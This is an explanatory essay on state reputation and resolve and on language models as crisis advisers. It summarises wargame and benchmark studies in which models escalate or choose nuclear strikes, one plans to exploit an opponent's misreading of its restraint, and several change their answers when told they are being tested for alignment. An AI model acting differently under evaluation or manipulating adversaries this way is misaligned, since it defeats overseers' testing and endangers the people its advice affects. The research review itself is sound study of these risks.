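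Survey experiments in the United States, South Korea and China tested credibility more directly. Americans who read about the withdrawal tended to think it would damage their country's credibility in East Asia. The researchers found no such effect among South Koreans or Chinese, who became more confident in America's commitments when they read that the withdrawal might free forces for their region. Snyder and Diesing saw the same mismatch in the archives, with people worrying about inferences that others did not seem to draw.

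The surveys cannot show what the Chinese and Russian governments concluded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results do not apply directly either, because their measure of a bad reputation covers countries that yielded without using force, and the United States had fought in Afghanistan for 20 years. An observer could conclude from the withdrawal that the United States eventually gives up, or from the length of the war that it will persist for a long time.

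Clearer military moves can be ambiguous too. When China held exercises near Taiwan, some foreign observers saw a willingness to use force, while others saw a failure to carry out its threats. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026) examines how people judge China's resolve in a crisis, and questions whether capabilities, stakes, signals and past behaviour alone explain those judgements.

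### What the two sides now accept

Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021) review the newer research in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, and see a step towards consensus that reputation matters and progress on when it matters most. Maeda also describes the view that reputation matters as the prevailing one. The sceptics have had a good deal of influence too, as few researchers now defend the idea that every commitment depends on every other. The debate is now about when observers use past conduct and how much weight they give it.

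The evidence only partly shows when past conduct matters. It should count for more when the new dispute involves the same opponent or kind of issue, before a crisis, when there is little new information, and when the people who made the earlier decision are still in charge. It should count for less when the balance of power or the interests at stake already make the outcome obvious.

Jervis and colleagues think researchers concentrate too much on resolve and still pay too little attention to the observer's psychology. This is a serious gap because two governments with different fears can draw opposite lessons from the same retreat. A reputation for restraint may be just as important as one for resolve, because a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target expects to be left alone afterwards. A powerful state with a record of making further demands will find it hard to convince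 the target of that.

Agreement that reputation exists also leaves open how much a government should sacrifice for it. Suppose a country normally faces one new challenge every 20 years. If backing down doubles the risk in the first year, and the extra risk then fades evenly over ten years, the country can expect 0.05 × 5.5, or about 0.28, additional challenges. Most militarised disputes never become wars, so fighting a war to avoid that added risk would not be worthwhile unless the issue was worth fighting over anyway.

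The same calculation gives a different result for a country with commitments around the world. If it normally faces two challenges every five years, backing down would lead to about 2.2 more challenges over the decade, and some might come at the same time in different regions. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make a similar argument about the United States, which cannot concentrate its forces everywhere at once. Even so, they think a sacrifice as large as the one America made in Korea would be far too great today, because it no longer faces an adversary like the Soviet Union.

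## AI advice in crises: what the evidence on resolve implies

A government considering giving way in a dispute has to guess what other governments will conclude, and its officials can now ask a language model. It is hard to tell how many do, because public accounts of AI in foreign ministries mostly describe everyday work.

### What diplomats and soldiers use

The US State Department is the clearest case of regular AI use. According to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, and its internal system, StateChat, has grown from an early experiment into a department-wide tool. Many American diplomats therefore have access to a model, but this doesn't show what they ask it about rival states.

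Negotiators use models too. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, said in November 2026 that AI helps to prepare for talks. According to *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), by the Russian news agency APN, he described asking a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how the draft could better reflect Russia's position and concerns. APN could not tell whether he meant a Russian system, because he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI. One envoy's remarks don't show that Russian diplomats do this routinely.

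The military examples are closer to trials. The US Air Force's NIPRGPT lets service members experiment with language models (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*). In 2023, the US Defense Department tested five models on military planning in a simulated conflict, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, from the newsletter Wargaming Weekly (2026), lists AI in wargames at the US Marine Corps University and in NATO's games about the Arctic. The use of a model in a wargame does not show that commanders consult it in a crisis.

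Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model can still influence the assessments and options those humans receive, as Jensen and colleagues point out in their nuclear benchmark.

### Early experiments with models in command

Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model lead eight fictional nations for 14 days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

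In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. None of the five models de-escalated significantly in any scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes for about 7 per cent of its actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one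 another. Describing every member of a simulated team as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did.

Early restraint was also a weaker sign of later restraint in the models than in human experts. Expert teams that de-escalated in the first of the game's two moves became aggressive in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for teams that had been aggressive from the start. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86 and 100 per cent. The 65 per cent estimate could be off by about 14 points.

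These models are all old now, so their escalation rates are weak evidence about current systems. The two experiments are more useful as a warning that a model can make many of the same choices as experts and still differ from them in how well it maintains restraint.

### Advice that depends on the country and the menu

For a 2025 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the company Scale AI asked seven models for recommendations, which is closer to an adviser's job. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers put different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions.

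When the only options were force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were more restrained than those three models. When threatening force was also an option, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly recommended that. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added DeepSeek V3 for a conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, and found that it was among the more escalatory models.

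Jensen and colleagues found a different pattern in the later nuclear benchmark. Averaged over eight newer models, advice to threaten or use nuclear weapons was most common for North Korea, at 31 per cent, and least common for the United States, at about 10 per cent. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. The two benchmarks used different models and options, but together they suggest that a government can't correct for bias by assuming that models always favour force for the same countries.

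A model that avoids escalation in a crisis may still refuse to cooperate on arms control. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its answers about crises, more than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate in 69 per cent of its answers about arms control. Part of this reluctance may come from the multiple-choice format. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A government that asks an AI adviser only whether to concede may therefore not learn that it could make a conditional offer.

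More recent models also change their advice when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, the economic cost, and civilian and military deaths. The average answer was 20.7, and the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced the average to 7.3 and made civilian deaths the most important factor for 12 models. A ministry that openly tests an AI adviser before buying it may therefore see different priorities from those the adviser shows in daily use.

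### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied a country's past conduct to see how much it changes a model's estimate of resolve, and no published experiment seems to have done so yet. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It repeated three experiments on hawkish biases with GPT-4o playing the human participants. One tested whether people see more hostile intent behind a military incident when more people die, and another tested whether they like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. GPT-4o reproduced the direction of the human result in all three experiments when participants decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups.

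GPT-4o was imitating human respondents, so matching their biases was a success. The model can readily produce these biases, but it may not have them when it acts as an adviser.

Researchers could easily give models the experiment by Renshon and colleagues, which varied whether a country had stood firm before. If the text includes little else about the country, a model could reasonably give the past as much weight as people did. A more informative test would add the military balance, the stakes and a new leader to the prompt, and check whether the model then gives the past less weight. Researchers could also use real disputes with the names removed, and compare the models' estimates with what the countries did.

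### Conceding a minor point

Suppose Countries A and B both claim a small uninhabited reef, and B wants A's patrol boats to stop inspecting B's fishing vessels there. A gains almost nothing from the inspections, but its AI adviser warns that ending them will ruin A's credibility.

How much reputation A loses depends on how the concession comes about. Suppose other governments initially see a 60 per cent chance that A is resolute. If A ends the inspections during ordinary fisheries talks, they learn little, because a resolute government might do the same perhaps seven times in ten and an irresolute one nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, their estimate falls to 0.42 ÷ 0.78, or 54 per cent. They learn more if A gives way after B sends warships, because a resolute government might do this only two times in ten and an irresolute one eight times in ten. Their estimate then falls from 60 per cent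 to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or 27 per cent.

Expectations also depend on what the next dispute is about. Suppose A's main port is so valuable that a resolute A would defend it 95 per cent of the time and an irresolute A 85 per cent. For a second remote reef, the figures are 70 and 10 per cent. The table shows what other governments should then expect, in per cent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

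| What others expect of A | Before | After a concession in talks | After giving way to warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is resolute | 60 | 54 | 27 |
| It would defend its main port | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| It would defend a second reef | 46 | 42 | 26 |

The adviser's warning is largely right in one cell of the table, where A gives way to warships and another country wants the second reef. That country then has much more reason to try to take it. The historical evidence fits this case best, since countries that yielded over territory faced far more territorial challenges afterwards. A's officials should then ask which other countries claim any of A's reefs. If B is the only one, a public retreat and a secret one do similar damage. If there are several, a private settlement may limit the harm for as long as it stays secret.

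The warning is wrong about the port even after the worst kind of retreat, because everyone already knows from A's interests that it would fight. The warning also overstates what happens after ordinary talks. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied militarised disputes, so an adviser would be misusing their results if it applied them to a fisheries agreement.

If the leader who made the concession is about to leave office, observers may discount the concession somewhat, but Renshon and colleagues found that much of a country's reputation survives under a new leader. The officials should check whether the same people will handle the next dispute and whether the stakes will be similar.

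They should also consider what A would gain from standing firm. A government might earn a reputation for resolve by risking a clash over fishing inspections, but the risk is worthwhile only if a stronger reputation would prevent something worse. Greater credibility may also make a crisis more dangerous. In Payne's simulated crises, conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible, although his scoring rule rewarded escalation.

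There are reasons to expect an AI adviser to exaggerate the danger, though nobody has measured this directly. The models in Payne's simulated crises never made a concession, and the bias towards resolve that Panda and Reddie suspect in the training data could also affect advice. A model could easily learn governments' worry about credibility without learning the evidence against it.

Officials could usefully follow up by asking the adviser which governments will change their behaviour, in which dispute, and by how much. If it cannot name a likely challenger, it has given them little reason to refuse. They should also ask several times, because the models in the nuclear benchmark often changed their answers when researchers repeated a question.

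### A quiet rival may be weak, satisfied or waiting

The adviser also has to interpret B's record. Suppose B has stayed calm in four earlier disputes. It may be too weak to fight, strong but content with what it has, or strong and waiting for a better moment. If each kind of country would stay calm in nine out of ten minor disputes, those four disputes give no evidence about which kind B is. Telling A that B is weak may encourage A to push harder, while telling A that it is safe may encourage it to ignore preparations for an attack.

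Simulations suggest that both errors are plausible. In Payne's games, some of GPT-5.2's opponents lost because they relied on its past restraint. Payne also reports that one model planned to profit if its restraint was misread, writing that its opponent "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit".

In the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, the experts and all three models changed their choices depending on whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. The game's organisers told them which China wanted, but in a real crisis an AI adviser has to infer a rival's intentions, and it may do so too readily from the rival's capabilities. In one of the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 responded to another nation's new nuclear weapons with a full nuclear attack, explaining that it wanted to neutralise the threat and establish dominance in the region.

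B's forces, its aims and any approaching deadline are better evidence than another quiet month. The adviser should therefore say which of the three explanations, if any, the record rules out before recommending how to treat B.

### When both governments ask the same model

Governments A and B may well consult the same commercial model. Suppose it wrongly advises a government to stand firm in 30 per cent of the disputes in which both sides would do better to compromise, and a dispute becomes a crisis only if both refuse to compromise. If the governments used separate advisers with this error rate, and the errors were independent, both would get the bad advice in 9 per cent of these disputes. If they used copies of the same model that always made the same mistakes, both would get it in 30 per cent.

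Copies of a model don't always make the same choice, though. In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two agents, apparently running the same model, repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Each did better if both held back than if both attacked, but did best if it alone attacked. Of 80 games with no announced end, 65 per cent ended in an attack, and in nearly half of those only one side attacked.

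Almost all these attacks came in the first round, before either side had a record to judge. Reputation could not yet restrain the agents, so the outcome depended on what each expected of a stranger. This could matter at the start of a crisis between governments with little shared history.

Letting the agents send public messages reduced the share of games with an attack to 42.5 per cent. However, each side saw the other's messages only in later rounds, and most attacks still came in the first round. The reduction must therefore have come mainly from the prospect of communicating rather than from what the other side said.

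Two governments would also give the model different documents and instructions, and perhaps use it in different languages. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. These differences make the two governments less likely to get the same mistaken advice, but they make it harder for A to predict B's advice by questioning its own copy of the model.

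A could still use its copy to look for weaknesses, perhaps by testing hundreds of draft threats and sending B the one the model rates as most serious. Nobody appears to have shown this working between governments, but it would need little more than access to the same model. B would learn more from such a threat about how its adviser judges threats than about A's resolve.

### Whose reputation is at stake?

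If A ends the inspections on a model's advice, observers must decide whether this shows something about A's leader, the country or the model. Research on automated nuclear threats offers some evidence on how people judge a state that hands part of a decision to a machine.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) starts from Schelling's idea that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it gives up the chance to back out. A leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war, but a machine set to launch under certain conditions won't delay unless someone programmes it to. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

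Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly varied whether Russia's threat was vague, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear with an automated system to carry it out.

Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones and made participants more willing to give in. All three surveys produced some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with vague threats, they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more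 likely, while members of Parliament did not.

The automated system makes a threat believable because others know that it limits the leader's choice. An AI adviser leaves the choice with the leader, and other governments may not know that it exists. The survey results therefore don't suggest that consulting a model would make a government look more resolute.

If observers suspect that a machine is making some of the decisions, they should learn less about a leader's resolve from each one, so the leader should lose less reputation by conceding and gain less by standing firm. In the case where B sends warships, if there were an even chance that A's government was following a model that concedes half the time, whatever the leader's resolve, a concession would lower the estimate that A's leader is resolute from 60 to 45 per cent, instead of 27. Standing firm would raise it to 74 per cent, instead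 of 86.

What observers learn about the model may also become outdated. A new version can behave quite differently from the old one, as Affonso found in the ten-round dilemmas, and the government may not announce the change. Rivals could then be relying on the record of a version the government no longer uses. But if the same leader keeps accepting a model's advice, observers can reasonably treat that willingness to follow it as part of the leader's own reputation.

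CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes a permanent channel through which the United States and China could clarify whether an apparent signal was official policy, a machine error or the work of someone manipulating the system. This might prevent some misunderstandings. But a government that regrets a deliberate move has a reason to blame a machine, so any such explanation would need evidence, such as records of what the system recommended and who approved it.

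### Could a model correct human mistakes about reputation?

People make the adviser's mistake too. They worried about inferences that others rarely seemed to draw, both in the surveys about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and in Snyder and Diesing's archives. Officials could use a model to check what each foreign government has done after similar concessions, a step they may skip under pressure.

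Discussion does not reliably correct people's hawkish biases. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups initially saw an adversary as more resolved than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. In the original human experiments that they repeated with GPT-4o, neither discussion among equals nor a leader's consultation with advisers significantly reduced the biases. An AI adviser might help, but GPT-4o's success at imitating these biases is a reason to check whether the adviser shares them.

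A model may be more useful for questioning a judgement than for making one. Panda and Reddie, who oppose replacing human players in wargames with models, suggest using models to help players think through an adversary's possible responses and to search game records for places where players' stated reasons differ from their actions. In the reef dispute, one model could argue that a named rival will exploit the concession and another that it will not, each citing specific past disputes. Officials would need to assign these positions, since the simulated advisers in Lamparth and colleagues' game agreed too easily when left to themselves.

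Two other arguments for AI advice are that a model can read more diplomatic history in an hour than an official can in a month, and that it may be less prone to decisions driven by emotion. Rivera and colleagues mention both, but warn that people who depend on a model for complex information may start to follow its proposals with little thought. The model would then make most of the decisions, even though the leader kept the formal authority to decide.

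A foreign ministry could test whether the advice helps by asking officials to predict how particular governments will respond to a concession, first alone and then after consulting a model. It would then compare both predictions with what happened over the following year. The comparison should include concessions that nobody exploited, because reviewing only crises would miss most of the cases in which a warning about credibility was false.
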